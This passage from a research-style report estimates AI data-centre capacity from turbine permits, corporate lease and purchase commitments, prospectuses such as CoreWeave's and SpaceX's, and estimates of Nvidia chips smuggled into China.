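| October 2025, Memphis | Permit for 15 | 12 turbines |
| November 2025, Southaven | No permit | Neighbours complain of turbine noise |
| February 2026, Southaven | Application for 41 | 27 turbines |
| March 2026, Southaven | Permit for 41 | 33 turbines |

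The April 2025 count came from a small plane. Mayor Paul Young claimed that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, but thermal images taken that month showed heat from more than 30. An analyst relying on the permit application would have missed more than half of the turbines, and no permits had been approved. The Federation of American Scientists says instead that xAI received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The health department's reply to the records request makes that unlikely, and the Federation was probably referring to the January application.

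SELC is a party to the dispute, so its counts call for some caution, but others could check them. For Southaven, *'A different set of rules'*, by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, relies on the outlet's own thermal drone footage. The final row of the table is the least clear. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* describes a lawsuit filed a month after Mississippi approved 41 turbines. In it, the NAACP still treats the 27 turbines as unpermitted, so the permit may cover different machines from those in the photographs. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* adds that the six turbines xAI brought in that spring were among the largest on the site.

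Even a correct turbine count doesn't give the data centre's power. The 35 turbines in Memphis could generate 422 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, and the grid supplied another 150 MW. The total of 572 MW is nearly twice the roughly 300 MW that xAI had published for the site. Some of the turbines were probably spares, or smoothed out sudden changes in demand. The grid record alone would have given half the published figure. An estimate based on the cooling equipment gave a wide range, 200–500 MW, that included the published figure.

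County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need a permit because they were temporary, which would explain why the file was empty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected that argument in January 2026, when it revised its standards and stated that even portable turbines need permits. If states enforce this, operators will have to enter such turbines in the public record before running them. xAI kept adding turbines at Southaven after the EPA's statement.

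### Staying quiet in the United States

Many developers keep their names off the deed by buying land through affiliates, partly so that landowners don't raise their prices. MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate, bought the old power plant in Southaven in July 2025, and a search of the land records for "xAI" wouldn't have found the purchase. The real buyer usually becomes known when it applies for permits, recruits staff or faces a lawsuit.

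Developers also commonly ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing land, electricity or tax breaks. In Memphis, SELC says, officials spent months in closed-door talks with xAI and offered few details when the project became public. SELC also says that city officials didn't know how xAI would power the site. Both claims can be true if only a few people took part in the talks. This kind of secrecy mostly delays what outsiders learn, because an air permit for a large site normally goes out for public comment. The one in Memphis drew hundreds of people to a hearing, but xAI's choice to run turbines without a permit delayed that hearing by most of a year.

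Public-records requests can reveal some plans earlier. SELC used the federal Freedom of Information Act to get papers that xAI's consultants had sent to the EPA before a formal application. E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* reports that the power plans in those papers would need 40 to 90 turbines at the second Memphis site. The papers were a better guide to how much xAI was building than to where, since the eventual permit was for 41 turbines, at the low end of that range, but in Southaven, which is in another state and under a different regulator.

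Power requests can also overstate how much capacity will be built, because a developer that hasn't chosen a site may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. If it requests 500 MW from each of three utilities, and each adds the request to its forecast, the region's expected demand rises by 1,500 MW for a 500 MW project. GlobeSt calls projects that seek electricity without firm construction plans "phantom data centers". Epoch avoids most of them by listing a planned site only after construction has started, which in practice limits its outlook to two or three years.

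Texas addressed duplicate requests for power in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Customers asking for 75 MW or more must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure goes to the utility, so it improves the utility's forecast more than an outside analyst's. Developers don't have to disclose requests in other states.

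## 2025 to 2026: leases, joint ventures and share listings

The company that asks a utility for power is often not the one that will pay for the chips. This separation grew in 2025 and 2026, as hyperscalers arranged for other firms to borrow money and to construct and own the buildings. In return, the hyperscalers promised to rent the buildings, buy equipment and power, or cover another company's rent, and they disclose these promises in the notes to their accounts. Analysts could still see most of the chips in capital spending figures, but part of the construction moved to the accounts of companies that publish very little.

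### Promises in the notes

Purchase commitments stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, as Sean (2026) explains in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*. Leases on unfinished buildings work in much the same way, and the tenant discloses only the total rent it will owe until the landlord hands over the building. Neither counts as capex in the meantime.

Alphabet has made the largest commitments. In late October 2026 its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that the company had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations", as Fitzgerald quotes her. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives a total of $1.08 trillion from the quarterly filing, which matches the $1.076 trillion from the call after rounding.

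The filing also lists about $98.5 billion that Alphabet would owe only under certain conditions, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. That article gives two of the parts, and Sean (2026) gives two more in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*:

- $48.0 billion of guarantees on other companies' data-centre rent
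- $27.7 billion of further guarantees that Alphabet has promised to give
- $16.2 billion of guarantees for partners that buy power equipment
- $6.6 billion for AI chip systems that customers may sell back to Alphabet

They add up to exactly $98.5 billion, which suggests that nothing large is missing from the list.

The rent guarantees totalled only $16.9 billion in December 2025. With them, lenders will finance a building for a tenant that could not borrow as much on its own credit. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet pays, and it may then take over the lease or sublet the space. In its filing for June, Alphabet (2026) calls the other companies only "certain third parties". The filing shows that Alphabet guarantees rent on a lot of data-centre space, but analysts have to find the tenants and addresses elsewhere.

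Dividing the $924 billion by Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt gives about 24 GW, a serious overestimate of what Alphabet is building. Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* reports that the commitments also cover electricity, content licences and inventory. Some of that inventory consists of chip systems that Alphabet will sell to others. Only about $200.7 billion of the $811 billion that it had committed by June was short-term, which is close to the $195–205 billion it expects to spend on capex in 2026. The rest is a sign of long-range intentions, and it is new. Alphabet's total grew by nearly $500 billion in the three months to June alone.

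A capex series can miss large lease commitments. In June Alphabet had $20.6 billion of lease debt on its balance sheet and another $85.2 billion of future rent, mostly for data centres, on leases that had not begun. These start between 2026 and 2031 and run for up to 26 years. Epoch's capex series counts assets under new finance leases, but Alphabet obtained only $0.9 billion of these in the first half of 2026. Rent also covers the landlord's interest and profit, so the $85.2 billion doesn't measure the value of the buildings. Alphabet relies on landlords less than some of its rivals do. Ashkenazi told a Morgan Stanley conference in March that the company mostly builds its own data centres, according to a transcript from Alphabet (2026).

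The five hyperscalers have committed to spend more than $3 trillion, about $1.3 trillion of it on future leases and $1.9 trillion on purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Meta accounts for over $800 billion, just under half of which is rent on data centres whose leases have not begun. The newspaper warns that the companies' figures are hard to compare because Meta's include parts for consumer devices, Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, and Microsoft's purchase figure dates from June. The total is four times what the five will spend on capex in 2026 if Epoch's trend holds, but the commitments run for up to 30 years.

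### Meta's Louisiana and Texas projects

Meta owns 20% of each of its joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas. According to Fitzgerald, it has promised to fund 20% of an expected cost of $41 billion, or $8.2 billion, and will rent the finished sites from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

The Louisiana deal, which Meta announced in October 2025 at a cost of about $27 billion, worked like this:

1. **The stake.** Meta put its land and half-built structures into a joint venture, and funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl took 80%. Whatever Meta had already spent was in its earlier capex.
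2. **The borrowing.** Blue Owl's side raised most of the money through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own and borrow for one project. The SPV sold bonds to private investors led by the fund manager Pimco. This debt is on the SPV's books and not on Meta's.
3. **Construction.** The venture pays the builders, so Meta's capex leaves out most of the cost. Meta's own contributions would normally count as an investment in another company. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether they will turn up in its reported capex.
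4. **The wait.** Until the buildings are ready, Meta discloses the future rent only as part of its total for leases that have not begun.
5. **The lease.** When the lease starts, Meta adds the right to use the buildings to its assets and the rent it owes to its debts. Under an operating lease, none of this ever becomes capex. Under a finance lease, it enters Epoch's capex series at once but Meta's own figure only gradually.

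The $27 billion paid for buildings, power and cooling, so Meta presumably buys the chips itself and will report them as ordinary capital spending shortly before they go into use.

At Epoch's $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings and utilities, $41 billion would pay for 3.4 GW of IT power. The same conversion overstated Abilene's capacity by half, and correcting for that error gives about 2.3 GW. Filling 2.3 GW with computing equipment at $26 billion per gigawatt would cost Meta another $59 billion. Someone who followed only Meta's capex would first notice the two projects when that equipment arrived, two years or more after the bond sale made them public.

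The ventures don't yet distort Meta's capital spending figures much. Its partners' 80% share is about $33 billion, or roughly $8 billion a year if spent over four years, compared with the $135–145 billion Meta expects to spend itself in 2026. The roughly $400 billion of leases that have not begun leaves a much bigger gap in reported capital spending, because landlords are paying for those buildings now.

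### Oracle and the three owners at Abilene

Oracle relied most on other companies' buildings, so its capex is mostly computing equipment. Its leases cover the land, buildings and power, and it pays nothing on them until the landlord delivers a finished data centre with its utilities, according to Epoch AI. If all of the $35 billion that Oracle spent in the four quarters to November 2025 had gone into AI equipment, it would have equipped 1.35 GW at $26 billion per gigawatt. Using the all-in rate of $38 billion per gigawatt would understate that capacity by about a third, at 0.92 GW. Both figures are too high for AI alone, because Oracle also buys ordinary servers.

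Epoch allowed for this by raising its estimate of Oracle's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 6% to 7–8%. Oracle's expansion showed up in its leases before its capital spending. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle leased more than 2 GW of American data-centre capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company. Its capital spending tripled only afterwards, from about $11 billion in 2024.

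At Stargate Abilene, construction loans pointed to Crusoe and its partners as owners of the buildings, and capex and a reported chip order pointed to Oracle as owner of the chips, but only an announcement revealed that OpenAI was the user. The site's name doesn't identify its owner, because as far as Epoch knows, neither OpenAI nor the Stargate joint venture that it and its partners announced in January 2025 owns any part of the site. By early 2026 that venture seemed largely defunct. In March 2026 Abilene had about 590 MW of IT power and 510,000 H100e, all of which counts as Oracle's by chip ownership and OpenAI's by use.

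### Microsoft's cancelled leases

Cancelled leases can also be misleading. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later they estimated that it had abandoned about 2 GW of capacity in the United States and Europe. The analysts thought Microsoft had more space than it expected to need, and many investors took the news as the start of a retreat from AI.

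Epoch AI puts Microsoft's capex at about $110 billion in 2025, up from roughly $41 billion in 2023. By October 2026, Microsoft expected to spend $170 billion that year. It was also renting chips on a large scale. Microsoft is almost certainly the unnamed customer that provided 72% of CoreWeave's $5.1 billion revenue in 2025, or about $3.7 billion.

The analysts were right that Microsoft gave up the leases, and for a few months it did tell investors to expect slower growth. But TD Cowen attributed much of the pullback to a decision not to host more of OpenAI's training, and it reported that Google and Meta had taken some of the abandoned space. Oracle was expanding for OpenAI at the same time. The cancellations helped show which company would occupy certain buildings, but they were poor evidence of how much the industry, or even Microsoft, would build.

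### What CoreWeave's prospectus opened up

A private company can keep its chip count to itself until it wants to sell shares to the public. In the United States it must then file a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes the business in detail. CoreWeave filed one in March 2025. As the largest neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, it had good reason to tell investors how many it had:

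| End of year | Chips | Power | Chips added | Power added | Watts per added chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | | | |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 36,000 | 60 MW | 1,667 |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 197,000 | 290 MW | 1,472 |

Nearly all the chips CoreWeave added in 2024 were H100s and H200s, which draw the same power, so Epoch AI could use 1,472 watts as the IT power per chip, including its share of the server and network. As a check, Epoch's data-centre model gives 1,454 watts by adding 14% for other computing equipment to the server's 1,275 watts per chip.

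Epoch has to assume that CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power, excluding cooling. This fits the figures, because if the 1,472 watts per chip included cooling at a typical ratio of 1.4, the computing equipment would get only about 1,050 watts, less than the server alone draws.

The 2023 figure of 1,667 watts per chip is too high for an H100, probably because CoreWeave was retiring older chips as it added new ones. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet, freeing 5 MW. The new chips would then have used 65 MW, enough for about 44,200 chips at 1,472 watts each. Adding the 8,500 older chips that remained gives a fleet of 52,700, almost exactly what CoreWeave reported.

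In 2025 CoreWeave published its power capacity each quarter but no chip counts. Epoch converted the added megawatts into chips, a calculation that depends on the mix of Blackwell models. It estimates IT power at 2,080 watts per chip for the B200 and 2,258 for the later B300.

| 2025 | Capacity at the end | Added | Chips, if all H100 | Chips, if all B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 420 MW | 60 MW | 41,000 | 29,000 |
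| Second quarter | 470 MW | 50 MW | 34,000 | 24,000 |
| Third quarter | 590 MW | 120 MW | 82,000 | 58,000 |
| Fourth quarter | 850 MW | 260 MW | 177,000 | 125,000 |
| Year | | 490 MW | 333,000 | 236,000 |

Epoch assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also assumes that CoreWeave installed them about a quarter after Nvidia booked the sale, with the delay falling to about five weeks by the end of the year. On that basis, it estimates that CoreWeave added 237,000 to 258,000 chips, most of them Blackwells. This brought its operating fleet to about 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e, at the end of 2025.

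As an independent check, Epoch estimated CoreWeave's revenue for the year by pricing H100s at $2 an hour and Blackwells at $3, and assuming that customers rented 80% of them at any time. The estimate was $4.9 billion, and actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

The same filings help show how much computing other companies rent. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of its roughly $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer reached 10%. Meta, which had signed a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year, was therefore paying at most $800 million a year, so Epoch AI concluded that no more than about a third of the contracted computing was running.

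### SpaceX's listing and Anthropic's landlords

SpaceX, which had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI, filed a prospectus in May 2026 and listed its shares in June. It told investors that its two Colossus data centres in the Memphis area together provided about 1.0 GW of computing power. Earlier estimates of their capacity had relied on turbine counts, satellite images and company statements.

Other figures in the prospectus are harder to interpret. SpaceX's depreciation on AI chips rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. If it writes chips off over six years, it had on average about $10 billion more of them in service than in 2024. Its spending on "infrastructure" and cloud computing rose by about $1.8 billion, but SpaceX didn't separate what it paid other cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX probably spent $1–2 billion renting computing capacity in 2025. At $2 an hour for each H100e,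 that would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e for the full year, a small addition to the roughly 550,000 that SpaceX owned.

After the listing, SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to Colossus, according to Finance.ua, which cites the Financial Times. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $278 billion would pay for more than 7 GW. SpaceX could change these plans, and unlike Meta or Alphabet, it has no past forecasts as a listed company to compare with results. Amazon, the biggest spender of 2026, expects to spend $220 billion that year.

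SpaceX also rents out computing capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Google will pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, and the AI start-up Reflection has a smaller contract.

Google's price works out at about $11.50 per chip per hour. A SemiAnalysis survey in August 2025 put three-year rentals of Nvidia's GB200, probably a similar chip, at $3.30. An analyst who knew only what Google was paying and used the survey price would estimate about 380,000 chips, more than three times the actual number. Rental payments are therefore unreliable evidence of chip numbers when computing capacity is scarce, as it was in 2026.

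Much of the evidence about Anthropic comes from other companies: SpaceX, a landlord; Broadcom, a chip supplier; Amazon, which owns its largest campus; and OpenAI, a rival. OpenAI, which had an interest in the comparison, estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill for that year at $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it. A lower price is likely because Anthropic uses many Amazon and Google chips.

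Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at two Amazon campuses alone, which supports a high figure for its total computing capacity. Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips. It reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025:

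| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo, Amazon's campuses |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
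| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements, site estimates |

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is the best supported of those for companies that rent. Epoch took the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed and assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips matched what Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gave 1.64 million H100e. Nvidia's annual report also contains a hint of OpenAI's size. Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from its customers, and OpenAI describes itself in those words.

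The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on how their parent companies divide up their chips. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation and has said that around half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the total (about 1.58 million H100e). The 35% and 57% figures are largely judgement. Counting all of Google's chips as DeepMind's would give it twice OpenAI's computing capacity, but Epoch can't tell which of the two has more.

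The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Suppliers had sold about 20 million by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five therefore used 38% of the running total with three-month installation and about 47% with six-month installation. The second share is lower than 6.1 million out of 12 million because slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips.

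The leading developers probably used a minority of the world's AI chips, though how small a minority depends on how long chips take to install, which nobody has measured well. Much of the rest goes to recommendation systems for social media and advertising, smaller developers and other kinds of AI model. A large cluster in a company's accounts therefore isn't necessarily used to train frontier models.

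OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their computing capacity about fourfold a year, while the world's total grew about threefold. If those rates continued, the two companies' combined share, which Epoch put at 15–20%, would double in two and a half years.

### Counting the same money twice

Each company in the arrangement reports its own figures, so adding them together overstates the total. In a hypothetical 1 GW data centre, an SPV borrows $12 billion for the building, a cloud company buys $26 billion of equipment, and a developer signs a five-year contract at $10 billion a year. The three announcements add up to $88 billion, but the data centre costs only $38 billion, and the developer's payments will cover both the loan and the equipment. Chips can be double-counted in the same way. Adding the chips Anthropic uses to the chips SpaceX owns counts Colossus 1 twice, so Epoch subtracts rented-out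 capacity from SpaceXAI's total.

Suppliers that invest in their own customers make it harder to tell who is building computing capacity. Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone created Crux AI, which then signed a $16.8 billion contract with Google Cloud. The contract made up 36% of the growth in Google Cloud's order backlog in the third quarter of 2026, El Espectador reports. Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux and has promised it up to $10 billion in guarantees. Some of the new demand for Google's computing therefore depends on Alphabet's own credit.

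Alphabet has also agreed to invest up to $20 billion more in a private company by 2030 if that company meets certain targets. Alphabet doesn't name the company, but it is probably Anthropic, a large customer for Google's chips and cloud. Nvidia has invested in neoclouds that buy its chips. Epoch AI thinks it did so partly to keep a few hyperscalers from dominating the market. According to Finance.ua, Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell it chips.

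When a supplier funds a customer's purchases from it, the chips still exist and can be counted. But a backlog or purchase commitment is a less reliable sign of future building if the customer can pay only while the supplier keeps lending. Alphabet's notes disclose a total for its side of such deals, but not how much of the customer's order depends on it.

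## 2024 to 2026: state-backed and smuggled compute

American securities law requires Alphabet and Meta to disclose their commitments to landlords and partners. A state-owned builder may have no such obligation, and a company that obtains chips in violation of American export law has good reason to hide the purchase. Most of the evidence on state-backed and smuggled compute concerns China. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Between then and early 2026, Chinese companies couldn't legally import Nvidia's best chips.

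### What China still publishes

Several kinds of Chinese records remain public. Alibaba and Tencent report their capital spending every quarter, and the big state-owned telecoms companies, which also have outside shareholders, report theirs less often. Chip designers must publish a prospectus before listing their shares, as CoreWeave did. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimates from such reports and Epoch's data that Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100e (range 560,000 to 1.1 million). About 700,000 of that came from Huawei, which isn't listed and doesn't publish its chip sales.

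Some of the most important builders are private and publish almost nothing. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The figure comes from people familiar with the plan, not from a filing.

State investment funds in China have to list their capital and shareholders in the country's company register. The third phase of the national chip fund, often called the "Big Fund", registered in May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and the finance ministry as its largest shareholder. The fund mostly finances chip manufacturing, so its registration is at best an early sign of domestic chip supply and doesn't help to locate data centres.

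Officials also publish totals of computing capacity. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia at 363,000 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) in August 2026, nearly four times its level less than two years earlier. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) cites official documents listing 62 data-centre projects at various stages and about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing in Horinger, a development zone in the same region. These totals don't identify the owners or the chips.

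These figures also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed, but about 0.07 in 32-bit. China's target for 2025 was 300,000 petaflops in 32-bit, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The 788,000 petaflops that officials announced for June 2025 were in 16-bit, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). If Horinger's officials also used 16-bit, the zone has nearly 150,000 H100e.

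The June 2025 total converts to about 800,000 H100e in the same way. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gives 1.59 million petaflops for the end of that year, or about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's own count of legally imported, smuggled and domestically made chips in China adds up to 1.8 million. The two figures are surprisingly close, but it is suspicious that the official total doubled in six months. The research firm IDC had forecast a rise of only about a third, so officials may have changed what they counted.

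Some documents have disappeared after outsiders used them. In November 2026 Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* described a notice on Northwestern Polytechnical University's website about its purchase of two H200 chips the month before. The university does military research and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. When AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* covered the purchase, neither that notice nor a similar one from September was still accessible, so both can be used as evidence only because reporters had already seen them.

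Foreign researchers had already lost some access to corporate records in 2023, when the Chinese financial-data company Wind cut off certain overseas customers. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures on Chinese computing as lower bounds. They left China out of a chart of planned AI clusters because they had too little information about future projects.

### Plans for 115,000 restricted chips

Enough local approvals were still public in 2025 to support a large study. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, published that July, used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024 alone, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia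 AI GPUs*. Around 70% of the computing power was to go into a single compound in Xinjiang's Yiwu County.

An approval shows that officials agreed to what a developer said it wanted to build, but not that the developer had the chips or the money. KrASIA's *China plans vast AI buildout in Xinjiang* (2025) notes that the documents contained no clear plan for obtaining the chips, and American officials doubted that the developers could get so many. A developer that wants land or cheap electricity may also gain from listing the best available chips in its application.

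The study had stronger evidence for some of the sites. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had secured tenders for computing services, which means somebody had committed money or expected to deliver. Reporters also confirmed construction in Yiwu County, but Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had acquired the chips. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* includes that caveat directly below its headline, which contradicts it.

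The size of a plan can mislead too, because developers build in phases. Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 chips, but only 250 of the servers were for the first phase, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The approved total was therefore two and a half times what Nyocor first meant to install.

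Even the full plan was modest by American standards. At the usual 690 H100s per megawatt, its 115,000 chips would need about 167 MW of IT power, roughly a fifth of Stargate Abilene's.

### Epoch's smuggling estimate: the diverted chips

Whether such plans were realistic depends on how many restricted chips were reaching China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates the total up to the end of 2025, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each of those two points.

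For the supply end, its researchers listed twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. Together these involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost nine tenths:

- **Supermicro**, about 141,000 H100e. American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of what the front company ordered went there.
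- **Megaspeed**, about 111,000 H100e. This Singapore cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued equipment with only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are a gap in an inventory, and nobody has proved where they went.

Epoch AI then corrected the list for allegations that may be false or overstated and for cases that nobody has found. The correction for undetected cases is much the larger. A simplified version of the calculation, using the middle of Epoch's ranges, goes like this:

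1. Assume that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints, plus the ten small cases, give about 190,000 H100e.
2. Assume that the reporting is 80% accurate, which leaves about 153,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total |
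|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's simulation draws thousands of random values for each input instead of using midpoints. It gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% confidence interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simplified table covers almost the same range, which shows that much of the uncertainty comes from step 3.

Epoch's main text puts the detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives the range as 10% to 60%. The difference affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate. More importantly, nobody has measured the rate. Epoch based it partly on research showing that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes past shipments.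 That is reasonable, but tax authorities can audit a random sample to learn how much evasion they normally miss, and no one has done the equivalent for AI chips.

The detection rate probably also differs between large and small schemes. A $2.5 billion operation involves many people and invoices, while a seller who moves a few dozen chips may never attract attention. If large schemes account for most smuggling by volume, 25% may be too low and the true total smaller.

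### Epoch's smuggling estimate: the resellers

Selling restricted Nvidia chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers advertise, which has let reporters count them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

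Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives 117,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 143,000 chips. Epoch's published figure for 2024 is higher, at 169,000, because it also uses the diversion evidence and because a few very large dealers pull the total up.

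Epoch found less reporting for 2025, so it widened its range for the number of sellers. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July. The United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally in those months. Across both years, the reseller method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

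Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The result is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

The lower end of the final interval is higher than that of either interval used to produce it. Epoch acknowledges that averaging draws narrows the range, but the extra precision is real only if the two methods' errors are independent. They are not fully independent, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the evidence on resellers, and both methods depend on reporting by a few journalists. A lower end of around 200,000 would be easier to defend.

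### How the estimates compare

Epoch's estimate follows two earlier public ones. Grunewald and Fist, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – | – |
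| ChinaTalk | From CNAS | 216,000 | From CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The chip counts are closer than the totals in H100e because Epoch AI assumed a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024 it put more weight on H100s and H200s and less on the older A100. For 2025 it assumed that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which press reports and the Supermicro indictment support. ChinaTalk also simplified 2024 by counting each of CNAS's chips as a full H100. If ChinaTalk had used the table's 103,000 H100e for that year, its total would be 415,000.

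Agreement among the three estimates is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result and Epoch adapted CNAS's model of the resellers. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

By Epoch's count, about 466,000 chips of all kinds reached China illegally in the two years. The desert data centres in Bloomberg's study would have needed a quarter of them, a large but possible share for one group of projects.

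ChinaTalk adds about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies use through data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and calls this the least certain part of its 2.8 million total. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing serves customers based in China, and none would answer. The chips' owner is often a listed company whose accounts include the hardware but not the Chinese user.

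### Comparing two countries' customs records

Customs records offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on indictments. When a server is shipped from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Trade economists call these paired records mirror data, and a large gap between them suggests that someone described the goods differently at one end.

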